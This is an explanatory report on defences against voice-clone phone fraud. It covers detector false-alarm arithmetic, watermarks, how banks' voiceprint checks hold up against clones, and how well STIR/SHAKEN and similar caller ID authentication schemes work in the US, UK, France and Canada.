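If cloned calls are rare, most of the calls that even a good detector flags will be genuine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank receives a million calls, that 1 in 10,000 is cloned, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine calls. It would flag 90 cloned calls and about 10,000 genuine ones.

The detector catches 90 of the 100 cloned calls and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. The bank's staff therefore receive 10,089 alarms, of which 90, or 0.9 per cent, are for cloned calls.

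If *r* is the share of calls that are cloned, *c* the share of clones the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is very small, this share depends almost entirely on *r* and *f*. Catching all 100 clones instead of 90 would raise it only to 1 per cent. If Neural Defend's figure of one error in 1,300 recordings held for every call, the share would rise to about 11 per cent.

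The same detector would be no more useful on a consumer's phone than at the bank. Someone who receives ten calls a day would get a false warning about every ten days and a cloned call about once in three years, and would have learned to ignore the warnings by the time a cloned call came.

The bank can raise the share of alarms that are real by choosing which calls to screen. Suppose it runs the detector only when a caller asks to send a large sum to a new account, and 1 in 100 of those calls uses a cloned voice. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that 47.6 per cent of alarms are real at these rates. The detector is no more accurate than before, but it screens fewer genuine calls and so raises fewer false alarms. The paper also points out that the number of false alarms a bank should accept depends on what it does after an alarm. Calling a customer back before a large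 transfer takes little effort, so a bank can tolerate many false alarms there, but it could not block routine calls at the same rate.

The gain depends on cloned calls being concentrated in the group the bank screens, because any outside it go unchecked. To predict how useful an alarm will be, a bank would also need to know what share of calls are cloned, and no published figure exists. It can at least measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary customers before relying on it.

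### Watermarks

A company that generates speech can add a watermark, a signal that people cannot hear but software can find. If the software finds one, the speech almost certainly came from a generator that marks its output. A watermark does not prove fraud, however. King describes work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, and a bank that rejected every watermarked voice would reject such customers.

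A missing watermark is no evidence that a voice is real. Barrington and colleagues point out that unless every generator adds watermarks, scammers will switch to those that don't. Scammers can already do this with free models that run on a laptop.

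## Can a bank still recognise customers by their voice?

Some banks let customers prove who they are over the phone by speaking. Chase in the United States and HSBC in the United Kingdom both still offered this in mid-2026, three years after journalists from Vice and The Wall Street Journal got past banks' voice checks with cloned voices. Software checks the voice on these calls, so a clone can pass without convincing a person.

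### From speech to a score

A bank first has to enrol the customer by storing a sample of their voice. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes the steps for a product that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sold to call centres until recently. Staff confirmed the caller's identity another way, such as by asking for their mother's maiden name or a code sent by text message. The software then collected 30 seconds of speech, excluding silences, and converted it into a voiceprint, a mathematical representation of features such as pitch, rhythm and loudness. The caller could say anything. A company could also enrol customers in bulk from recordings of earlier calls, if the customers had consented.

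When the customer rang again, the software made a new voiceprint from 10 seconds of speech and compared it with the one stored for the person the caller claimed to be. This produced a similarity score, and the caller passed if the score reached a threshold. Each company had to choose its own threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's developer page *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

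Banks differ in what they ask customers to do. According to Chase's *Security as unique as your voice*, the bank builds the voiceprint from "more than 100" characteristics while the customer talks to staff, without the customer having to do anything extra. With HSBC's *Voice ID*, customers give their telephone security number and then say "My voice is my password" up to five times. They repeat the phrase on later calls.

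A voiceprint is only as trustworthy as the identity check at enrolment. If an impostor passes that check, the bank stores the impostor's voice under the customer's name, and from then on the software will accept the impostor as the customer.

### Where to set the threshold

No one sounds exactly the same twice, and two people can sound alike, so every threshold produces errors. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the system lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers it turns away.

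In this invented example, Ruth calls her bank ten times and scores 92, 90, 88, 87, 85, 83, 81, 78, 74 and, on a bad line, 66. Ten strangers who claim to be Ruth but speak in their own voices score 71, 62, 58, 55, 51, 47, 44, 40, 33 and 29. Ten calls using clones of Ruth's voice score 89, 86, 84, 82, 79, 77, 75, 72, 68 and 61.

| Threshold | Ruth's own calls rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
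|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 70 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 80 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 90 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 keeps out both strangers but also rejects three of Ruth's own calls. At 80 the bank could truthfully report a false acceptance rate of zero, because testers normally calculate that rate from people speaking in their own voices. The system would still accept four clones in ten. To keep out every clone, the bank would have to reject eight in ten of Ruth's own calls.

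NIST, the US standards institute, prohibits voice comparison and requires the biometrics it does allow to have a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. Testers must measure this rate with "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the customer, so it shows how often one person happens to resemble another. A voice clone is made from a recording of the customer and does not rely on chance resemblance, so a low false acceptance rate is almost no help in predicting whether the clone will pass.

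Banks also have a reason not to set the threshold very high, because they would reject more genuine customers. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If that were the true rate of fraud, a bank that rejected 5 per cent of genuine callers, the most NIST recommends for other biometrics, would turn away about 37 customers for every fraudster who called. HSBC and Chase ask rejected customers security questions, which takes up staff time and brings back the nuisance the voice check was meant to remove.

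A customer of first direct, an HSBC brand, complained that the software struggled with regional accents. In *DRN-5929733*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision from early 2026, the ombudsman found no evidence for this and thought a poor connection might explain why the customer failed the check. The decision relied partly on the bank's confidential explanation, so it doesn't show how well the software handles different accents.

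### Checking that the speaker is live

A similarity score cannot show whether a voice came from a live person, so vendors add a second check, usually called liveness detection. It looks for signs that the sound is a recording or computer-generated speech, and it produces its own score with its own threshold. Detectors of this kind have trouble with speech from new generators and with audio sent over telephone lines.

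A company can check whether a voice matches a customer's without checking whether it is fake. In Amazon's product, the spoofing score came with the fraud detection feature, so a company that switched on only speaker authentication didn't receive one. It would have seen a cloned voice as a good match, with no warning.

Liveness checks can also exclude genuine customers. HSBC advises people who use a voice box or speech synthesiser against enrolling, because they would sound as though someone was playing their voice through a speaker. It adds that some of these machines use the same voice, so two customers' voices could match.

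### Tests against clones

The clearest published measurement comes from *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese bank WeBank. They set a speaker-recognition model to accept 0.01 per cent of human impostors, which is NIST's 1 in 10,000, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems. The model accepted 43, 56 and 83 per cent of the speech from the three systems, so it was thousands of times more likely to accept a clone than a human impostor.

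For comparison, NIST recommends that a biometric system accept fewer than 7 per cent of deliberate attempts to fool it with an imitation.

The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the experiment tested a research model that the team trained on public recordings. A bank's product might do better or worse. The team also had 20 minutes of speech from each person, far more than many fraudsters would have, and did not play the clones over a telephone line. The results show that a system can have a very low false acceptance rate and still accept clones at a very high rate, but they don't give the chance that a clone would pass at HSBC or Chase.

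Hong and colleagues also tested a detector of synthetic speech. Its equal error rate was 0.83 per cent when the fakes came from the same systems as its training data, and 24.84 per cent on a small set of 326 recordings that included fakes from eight unfamiliar systems. Background noise raised the rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, but adding noise to the training data brought it down to 2.55 per cent. A vendor can therefore largely fix the noise problem in advance, but not the problem of unfamiliar generators.

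These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many clones would pass both checks if the checks failed independently and the operator set the detector at its equal error rate. For familiar generators, the share would be below 1 per cent. For unfamiliar ones, it would be 11 to 21 per cent, and the detector would also flag a quarter of genuine speech. The real share would probably be higher, since a better clone is likely to do well on both checks.

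Vendors publish better results, but from easier tests. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that a product from Veridas blocked every attack in an independent laboratory's test against an international standard, but this was the standard's level 1 test, which covers the simplest attacks. Staff also have to act on what a detection model reports, and Goldstein and Sattar write that many models are hard for front-line staff to interpret. They give no measurements, and both work for a fraud-detection company, though their claim is unfavourable to products like their own.

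There is less evidence about banks' live systems. Journalists showed in 2023 that a cloned voice could pass a real bank's check, but they made too few attempts to measure how often that happens.

### Should a voice count as evidence at all?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told bankers at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that letting someone move a lot of money on the basis of a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing". Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, quotes him as adding that AI had "fully defeated that". The Decoder's *Sam Altman warns of "significant, impending fraud crisis" due to AI* gives a fuller quotation with a broader claim, that AI had defeated "most of the ways that people authenticate currently, other than passwords".

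Hong's results support the narrower claim about voiceprints, but the broader claim goes too far because cloning a customer's voice does not give a fraudster the customer's phone or bank card. The exception for passwords is also odd, since a caller posing as bank staff can talk a customer into reading one out.

OpenAI had already urged businesses in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication before it launched its own voice cloning tool, and it was still holding that tool back in August 2025, according to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. Altman told the bankers that other people would release the technology anyway, and by 2026 they had.

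NIST's guidance on other biometrics helps explain why a voice on the telephone is a poor way to verify a customer. NIST recommends making the comparison on the customer's own device, because an attack on a central system can reach many accounts. It also recommends that the organisation check the integrity of the sensor, such as a fingerprint reader. A bank that recognises callers by voice makes the comparison centrally, and the sensor is whatever telephone the caller uses.

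Some of the criticism comes from competitors. In *Challenges in voice biometrics*, Forrest (2024) calls voice one of the most vulnerable biometrics and recommends the face instead. Forrest is chief technology officer of iProov, which sells face biometrics. The article is still right that a bank cannot use voice to check a new customer, because it has no earlier recording to compare with.

European rules are more permissive than NIST's. The European Union's 2015 payment services directive requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer logs in to an account online or makes an electronic payment. The bank must combine at least two independent kinds of evidence from three: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and a feature of the customer's body. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, accepted voice recognition as evidence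 of the third kind, so a voice can supply only one of the two required pieces. The directive's preamble treats payments ordered by telephone as outside this requirement, so the rule does not apply to the calls on which banks most often rely on voice.

Those who would keep voice biometrics argue for using it alongside other evidence. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, said voice ID had long been known to be "spoofable". He recommended combining it with a PIN or a security question, liveness detection, and signs such as how a customer types. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank, which uses biometrics at login, also favoured adding other checks over abandoning biometrics. ValidSoft, which has a more direct interest because it sells voice authentication, responded to Amazon's withdrawal by arguing that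 the method works when specialists build it.

A voice check can still add some security as one of several layers. If a bank requires a PIN and a matching voice, a fraudster needs both, and the voice check cannot weaken the PIN. A match is no longer informative, but a mismatch still is, because it catches fraudsters who have not used a clone. However, staff who see that the voice matched may ask fewer questions.

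Banks that offer voice recognition promote it as a way to skip another check. Enrolled HSBC customers give an account or card number and then their voice "instead of" two random digits from their security number. Chase presents its version as a way to reduce the need for security questions. Because an account number is hardly a secret, a customer who uses voice this way may be giving only one real piece of evidence.

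Whether that swap makes the account safer depends on the fraudster. A fraudster who doesn't know the security number has about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing two of its digits. If HSBC's software performed like the model that Hong and colleagues tested, the fraudster's own voice would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, which is 100 times lower. A clone of the customer's voice would have at least a 43 in 100 chance, more than 40 times the chance of guessing the digits. A fraudster who has already tricked the customer into revealing the number would pass the digits check every time, so only the voice check could stop them.

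Mitchell argues that the greatest danger from synthetic speech is a caller who poses as bank staff and gets credentials or payments from the customer, which threatens passwords and security answers far more than biometrics. This is a fair argument against replacing voice with security questions, but voice biometrics don't help when the customer is tricked into making the payment, because the voice is genuine.

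### What banks and vendors have done

Before voice cloning became cheap, banks had good reasons to like voice recognition. HSBC UK (2021) reported that Voice ID had 2.8 million active users and had stopped telephone fraudsters from taking almost £249 million in a year, while the rate of attempted fraud fell by half. These are the bank's own figures, and the amount saved is hard to measure because nobody knows how many of the blocked callers would have got any money.

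After the journalists' tests in 2023, the visible changes were mostly added safeguards. In spring 2025 American Banker asked 125 executives from banks, credit unions and the payments industry how they were responding to deepfakes. One in three had already faced such attacks and changed their processes, 47 per cent were preparing for them, and 20 per cent had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes of all kinds, so it does not measure how many changed their voice checks. Chase began developing systems to detect fake voices on incoming calls, according to Mobile ID World's *JPMorgan Chase Enhances Mobile Banking Security with Anti-Deepfake Measures and Passkeys*. Chase also tells customers that staff may ask for more verification depending on the request, so a matching voice does not automatically give access to every service.

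Large banks seem to have kept voice recognition. HSBC, first direct and Chase use it, as does Halifax in the UK, though the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088* records that it is not suitable for every customer. Others adopted it after the 2023 tests. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that Bank of Ireland, which takes more than 11,000 calls a day, was introducing voice biometrics, and in 2025 that Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts would let its nearly 200,000 members into their accounts "with just their voice". It is hard to find a large bank that has announced dropping the technology, although a bank could withdraw it quietly.

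Some banks still give customers assurances that the evidence no longer supports. In July 2026 HSBC still told customers on its page that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". In the first direct case, the ombudsman accepted that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", and gave this as a reason why it was fair for the bank to rely on Voice ID. The customer had complained about accents and consent, so nobody had asked the ombudsman to consider cloning. But if someone used a cloned voice to get into a customer's account, the bank, and perhaps an ombudsman, could start from the belief that this was impossible.

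The large technology companies have been less committed to voice recognition than the banks. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID in May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. It directed existing customers to Pindrop, a specialist company, and let them transfer their callers' biometric data. Google removed references to its rival product, Speaker ID, from its website in July 2025. Microsoft bought Nuance in 2022, when Nuance held 80 to 90 per cent of the market. By 2025 Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, was describing Nuance's product, Gatekeeper, as fading. Smallman knew of no end date for it, but ValidSoft referred to announcements that Microsoft was ending it.

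Amazon gave no reason beyond "careful consideration". Mitchell calls voice biometrics a marginal product for all three companies. Smallman, speaking only of Amazon and Google, said that synthetic speech was becoming harder to detect, and that the growing risk to their reputations made it easier to leave. Smallman also said their products lacked the lists of known fraudsters and the synthetic speech detection that top banks needed. Amazon's documentation describes both features, so at least for Amazon the criticism can only be that they were not good enough. Simon Marchand, another consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon had invested too little in a technology it did not understand. On any of these accounts, the withdrawals are weak evidence that voice cloning had made voice biometrics unworkable.

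Microsoft returned to voice biometrics in August 2026, when *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced it as a built-in feature of the company's call-centre software. Microsoft planned a public preview for 31 August and general availability for 15 September. The feature can verify callers whether they are speaking to a person or to an AI agent acting for the company, and can do so before they reach staff. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several checks but makes one-time passwords optional, so each company decides whether a caller needs anything more than a voice.

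## What does an authenticated caller ID prove?

A caller's number should be easier to check than their voice, because a telephone company issued the number and knows which customer has it. But the network lets callers choose the number they display. Caller ID spoofing abuses this freedom, though many callers have honest reasons to use it. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives two examples in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a call centre that rings on behalf of several businesses and an organisation that wants all its offices to show one number.

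The American remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which telephone companies digitally sign the caller's number so that the receiving company can check it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, developed the basic method, and ATIS, a telecoms standards body, worked out with an industry association how telephone companies should apply it. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make companies adopt the standards, with a general deadline of 30 June 2021.

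### One call, from signature to check

Suppose Ruth calls her bank from her mobile phone. Her mobile company recognises her account and SIM card, then builds a small record called a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token). Wendt and Barnes (2019) give an example PASSporT with five entries in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*.

| Entry | Value in the example | Meaning |
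|---|---|---|
| attest | A | The attestation, a grade for how well the signing company knows the caller and the caller's right to the number |
| dest | 12155550131 | The number called |
| iat | 1443208345 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| orig | 12155550121 | The calling number |
| origid | A 36-character code | The point in the signing company's network where the call began |

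The company signs this record with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. Software calculates the signature from the key and the record's contents, so if anyone changes a digit on the way, the signature no longer matches. The message that sets up the call carries the record, the signature and the address of the company's certificate. The certificate contains a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

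The bank's telephone company fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and checks the signature. It also compares the two numbers and the time in the record with those of the incoming call, so that nobody can attach a genuine record to a different call.

A valid signature shows which company made the record and that nobody has altered it since. *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018) says the signature is meant to protect the integrity of the caller's identity and let the receiving end verify it. Companies that handle the call can read the record, although the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, suggests secrecy by describing the first company as "encrypting" the information and the second as decrypting it.

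A valid signature does not show that the record is true. As Wendt and Barnes explain, the receiving company has nothing in the call to check the attestation against. If Ruth's mobile company gave an A to a caller who deserved a C, the signature would still be valid. Her company could not easily deny afterwards that it had given the A, which helps investigators but not the person who has just answered the phone.

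### Attestations A, B and C

A company may give an A only if it meets three conditions. It must be responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based telephone network. It must have a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and be able to identify them. It must also have verified that the customer is associated with the number.

| Attestation | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
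| A, full | All three | Ruth calls from the number her mobile company issued to her |
| B, partial | The company put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the customer's link to the number | A firm buys outgoing calls from one telephone company and displays a number that another company issued |
| C, gateway | The company has no relationship with whoever made the call | A US company receives a call from a foreign network and passes it on |

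The standards also let a company give a C when it cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B, although guidance from the industry body that governs the system lists a C as improper when it comes from the company where the call began. A B or a C means that the signing company doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing, not that the number is spoofed.

Even an A depends on how the signing company interprets two of the conditions. The "customer" may be a reseller that sells phone service to other people, so the signing company may never have dealt with the person speaking. Industry groups asked the FCC to limit "customer" to the person or organisation that makes the call, but the FCC declined in its final rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025). The standards also let each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number.

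Lingo Telecom, which carried the New Hampshire robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice, gave 3,978 of them an A-level attestation, the highest caller ID authentication rating. It relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used, and did not check for evidence that the customer held the number displayed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that a general assurance should no longer be enough.

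### Who may sign

The Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry-run body, sets the rules. The Policy Administrator, a company called iconectiv, applies them and issues a token to each telephone company that qualifies. The telephone company presents the token to a certification authority, one of 11 in April 2026, and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, so the telephone company must present its token again to keep signing calls.

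To get a certificate for signing calls, a telephone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry code number, and an entry in the FCC's database of companies' measures against robocalls. The FCC objects that these requirements don't establish whether the applicant is a legitimate business. A certificate therefore identifies the company that signed the call but is poor evidence that the company vets its customers.

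By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 companies could sign calls, including over 550 that had joined that year. Many had previously let a third party sign with the third party's certificate. Since 18 September 2025, FCC rules have allowed a third party to do the technical work only if the telephone company chooses the attestation and the signature uses the telephone company's certificate. Investigators can now see from the signature which company chose the attestation.

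The Policy Administrator can revoke a company's token, which stops the company from getting new certificates. According to STI-GA, in 2025 the Administrator revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees, later restoring 40, and 99 for missing revenue data, later restoring 20. Seven more companies faced revocation after the FCC deleted their entries from its robocall database. STI-GA's rules also allow revocation for false attestations, and it has revoked tokens after FCC enforcement. But it told the FCC that the only companies it had permanently removed on its own initiative were those with unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It said that companies that drew complaints about their attestations had corrected their practices, either before losing their tokens or in time to get them back. The FCC thinks STI-GA may be too forgiving, and has proposed that STI-GA seek out evidence of misuse and remove offenders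 permanently.

### What a correct A leaves open

If every phone company gave attestations correctly, an A attestation would prove that the number is genuine, but not who is holding the phone. Wendt and Barnes say the verified association typically links a customer's account to a device, such as a particular SIM card. Calls that Ruth's son makes from her phone therefore get an A. A stranger who has had her number moved to a new SIM also gets an A, because the company's records now link that SIM to her. A call from a business number may come from any employee with access to the line.

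The signature cannot cover the voice, because the telephone company signs the record while setting up the call, before anyone speaks. It also doesn't depend on the caller's intentions. A fraudster who openly rents a number has a right to display it, so a call showing that number qualifies for an A-level attestation.

An authenticated caller ID shows only that a company has vouched for the number. The FCC claimed more than this in its April 2025 notice, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, when it wrote that authentication "gives subscribers trust that callers are who they say they are".

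A signed number helps most when the fraud depends on displaying a particular number, as it often does when a caller poses as bank staff. A caller with no right to use the bank's number should not get an A, so the customer's telephone company has a reason to block the call or label it suspicious. The same applies to a caller who displays a police station's published number.

When someone calls a bank claiming to be a customer, the bank can use the attestation if its telephone company passes it on. An A grade for the number in the customer's file is evidence that the call comes from the customer's line, and a lower grade is a reason to ask more questions. The bank would still need to check for a recent SIM card change.

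When a caller poses as a relative, the signature matters only if the call displays the relative's number. A reliable signature would make it harder to pair a cloned voice with that number, as researchers did in the experiment on friends and relatives. But a caller who claims to be using a borrowed phone doesn't need the relative's number and can call from a number that receives an A-level attestation.

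Signed numbers would help least with frauds on large companies. The Fideuram fraud began with a WhatsApp message and the Arup employee was deceived on a video call, and STIR/SHAKEN covers neither. On an ordinary phone call, a signed company number is some reassurance that a manager is genuine, but managers also call from hotels and personal phones, so staff could not refuse every call from another number.

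### Why signatures go missing

The signature travels in a field of the message that sets up an internet-based call. Older parts of the telephone network use signalling that has no place for this field, so a call that passes through them loses its signature. One old section in the middle of the route is enough to remove it, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. A company further along may sign the call again, but it has no relationship with the caller and can properly give only a C attestation.

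Ruth's genuine call may therefore reach her bank unsigned or with a C, just as a spoofed call may. Until nearly all calls arrive with their signatures intact, a bank that refused every call without an A would turn away many honest customers. The FCC requires companies with older networks either to upgrade them or to help develop another method of authentication. It prefers upgrades, but in April 2025 it also began considering whether to make companies use one of the existing methods for older networks.

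### A verified name on the screen

People recognise only a few numbers, so even a correctly signed one may mean nothing to them. Branded calling displays a verified name alongside the number, and sometimes other details about the caller or the call. *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Rich Call Data* (Wendt and Peterson, 2025) adds this information to the signed record, so that the receiving company can detect any alteration.

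The signature protects the name from tampering, as it does the number, but does not prove that the name is true, so somebody must first check that the caller is entitled to use it. In a scheme run by CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade body, a business submits a complete list of its numbers to be checked against outside databases and formally declares its right to use them. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that any company that shows customers that a call has an A-level attestation must also show a verified caller identity.

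A verified name would help against callers posing as banks or public bodies, because the customer would no longer need to know the right number. It would do little against someone posing as a relative, or as a customer when calling a bank, since the schemes are designed for organisations. The name identifies the organisation, not the employee. Customers can treat a missing name as a warning only if their bank's genuine calls always show one.

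### The United Kingdom, France and Canada

Ofcom consulted in 2023 on a system like STIR/SHAKEN and decided in February 2024 not to proceed for the time being. In *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024), it reasoned that foreign companies would not have to follow British rules, so most calls from abroad with foreign numbers could not be fully verified. Signatures alone would not stop callers abroad from displaying UK mobile numbers either. Ofcom expected the system to be complex, costly and slow to introduce, and thought other measures could reduce spoofing sooner.

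Consumer groups generally supported the idea, while telephone companies doubted that it would work. TalkTalk told Ofcom that the vast majority of the scam calls it investigated had entered its network from international carriers. It also reported that calls to its contact centres fell by about 60 per cent after it began blocking calls from abroad that showed UK non-mobile numbers. This before-and-after figure comes from one company, but it supports Ofcom's choice to concentrate on calls from abroad. Ireland's regulator had declined to adopt STIR/SHAKEN in 2023, partly because the system needs internet-based networks. Both regulators said they might reconsider.

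The British alternative is to look at where a call enters the network. Ofcom expects telephone companies to block calls that arrive from abroad showing a UK landline number, with a few exceptions. Ofcom also keeps a list of numbers that are never used for outgoing calls, including some belonging to banks, so companies can block any call that displays one.

Incoming calls that show UK mobile numbers are harder to block because some come from British travellers phoning home. Calls made over 4G or 5G pass through the traveller's own mobile company, which checks the number. Calls on older connections can reach the UK without that check, so Ofcom has exempted UK mobile numbers from blocking. British mobile networks reported about six times as many incoming calls showing UK mobile numbers as they knew to be genuine, although some of the others came from legitimate internet-based services. From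 15 July 2027, Ofcom expects companies to withhold the number on any such call they cannot verify.

The call will still go through, and many people may answer it. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number and 17 per cent a withheld one. A call from a real daughter abroad on an older connection will also show no number, so her parents cannot treat a withheld number as proof of fraud. The British rules can remove false numbers from calls from abroad, but they don't give people receiving calls made within the UK any evidence that the numbers are genuine.

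A 2020 French law requires telephone companies to authenticate the caller's number and cut off calls that fail, whereas American companies may still connect unsigned calls. French companies began phasing in authentication in October 2024. Roaming caused the same difficulty as in the UK, and *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025), by the regulator Arcep, describes the response. Since 1 January 2026 companies have had to hide unauthenticated French mobile numbers on calls from abroad. More than 80 per cent of calls from French customers travelling abroad were already authenticated by the end of 2025, so the rule hides the number on a minority of those calls.

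Arcep also decided that each customer's contract must list the numbers the customer may display, and that the telephone company must block the use of any other. This is a stronger check than the American standards require, and would have exposed the gap in Lingo Telecom's procedure. The French system still depends on every company complying. In January 2026, after spoofing reports had risen from 531 in 2023 to more than 19,000 in 2025, Arcep opened an enquiry into all the companies that assign French numbers, according to *Combatting scam calls* (2026).

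Canada's regulator, the CRTC, has required STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based calls as a condition of providing service since 30 November 2021, and a separate Canadian governance authority issues the tokens. In *Reduction of reporting requirements for STIR/SHAKEN* (2025), the CRTC found that companies with tokens were on average authenticating the vast majority of those calls, and it ended most routine progress reports. In March 2026 it required all voice providers to help trace calls back to their source (*Mandatory call traceback participation for all providers of voice telecommunications services*).

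Each country has its own authority, so a company must be able to recognise another country's certificates before it can check signatures from there. STI-GA reported at the end of 2025 that it had agreed the requirements for automatically checking US-signed calls in Canada, with the change due in early 2026. Any other country that wants its system to work with the American one must first pass a policy review, and an outside agency will run background checks on its governance authority and the people who set it up.

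## Has caller ID authentication reduced fraudulent calls?

American telephone companies have been deploying caller ID authentication for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026), which accompanied the FCC's May 2026 vote to propose stricter rules. More calls now carry signatures, which help investigators find the company that let a bad call onto the network, but there is little sign that fraudulent calls have become rarer.

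### How many calls arrive signed

Two companies, Transaction Network Services (TNS) and TransNexus, publish regular counts. Both sell products that identify or block robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated message), so they have a commercial interest in the view that signatures alone are not enough. Neither company's figures cover every American call, because they come from carriers that use its products.

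TNS (2026) found that 85 per cent of traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025. Of those signed calls, 93 per cent had an A attestation, the highest grade, so about 79 per cent of all calls between these carriers had one. Only 17.5 per cent of traffic between smaller carriers was signed. TNS blames this on the slow replacement of older networks and says fraudsters hide their campaigns among the smaller carriers.

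The largest carriers stopped improving some time ago. TNS (2024) put them at 85 per cent for 2023. The half-year report, TNS (2026), again put them at about 85 per cent, and carriers outside the top seven at about 20 per cent.

TransNexus measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they reach the company that delivers them. The share was 38.0 per cent in September 2025, the lowest in 18 months (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). By August 2026 it had reached 54.8 per cent, the highest since the firm began publishing monthly figures in 2021 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). A third of the rise came in July alone, so the rise may be partly due to one large carrier or a change in TransNexus's customers.

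In August, 33.8 per cent of the calls that TransNexus's customers received had an A grade, 5.7 per cent a B and 8.0 per cent a C. These add up to 47.5 per cent, about 7 points less than the share of calls that were signed, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. By either figure, about half of the calls had no usable grade, so a bank still can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

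### A grades from the worst carriers

In the record of the FCC's May 2026 proposal, the credit-reporting company TransUnion stated that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten most prolific robocall providers carried an A-level attestation. The figure matches the one TransNexus gave for September 2025. TransNexus ranks these providers by the percentage of their signed calls that are robocalls, so a small carrier can make the list. The 89.4 per cent covers all the calls these providers signed, including legitimate ones.

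The figure has changed a good deal since then. It was 88.1 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and 98.6 per cent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

| Month | Calls that arrived signed | Calls from the ten worst signers that had an A |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 89.4% |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 88.1% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 98.6% |
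| August 2026 | 54.8% | 71% |

The August drop is not clear evidence of reform. The ten carriers on the list can change from month to month, and 27 per cent of their calls that month had C-level attestation. TransNexus identified 69 per cent of those calls as robocalls.

Across all carriers, calls with an A were still the least likely to be identified as robocalls. In August, TransNexus identified 1.6 per cent of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8 per cent of those with a B and 7.8 per cent of those with a C. But A, the best grade, is also by far the most common. Out of 10,000 calls, 3,380 had an A, and 1.6 per cent of those is 54 robocalls. The same calculation gives 22 robocalls with a B and 62 with a C, so about 39 per cent of the graded robocalls had an A.

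These figures don't measure spoofing, because robocalls can show a genuine number and some are lawful. TNS comes closer in its half-year report, finding that 17 per cent of confirmed spoofed calls had an A. If about a third of genuine calls have one, as the TransNexus figures suggest, an A halves the odds that a call is spoofed. At the rate TNS found for calls between the largest carriers, an A cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be. Both estimates probably overstate how much an A lowers the odds, because spoofed calls with an A are harder to recognise and so less likely to be confirmed.

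TNS also describes fraudsters who call through SIM cards inside a carrier's own network, and treats the A grades on these calls as a failure of the system. But the grade may be correct if the displayed number really belongs to the SIM card, since the grade applies only to the number.

### Why carriers accept the traffic

A small group of companies seems to handle most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a telecoms company that campaigns for tougher rules, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the unlawful calls in its sample, and 45 carriers for 90 per cent. By comparison, the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every voice provider must describe its measures against illegal calls, held 10,872 filings in April 2026. A different sample might have produced a different list of carriers, but ZipDX's figures would have to be badly wrong for general carelessness among providers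 to explain the problem.

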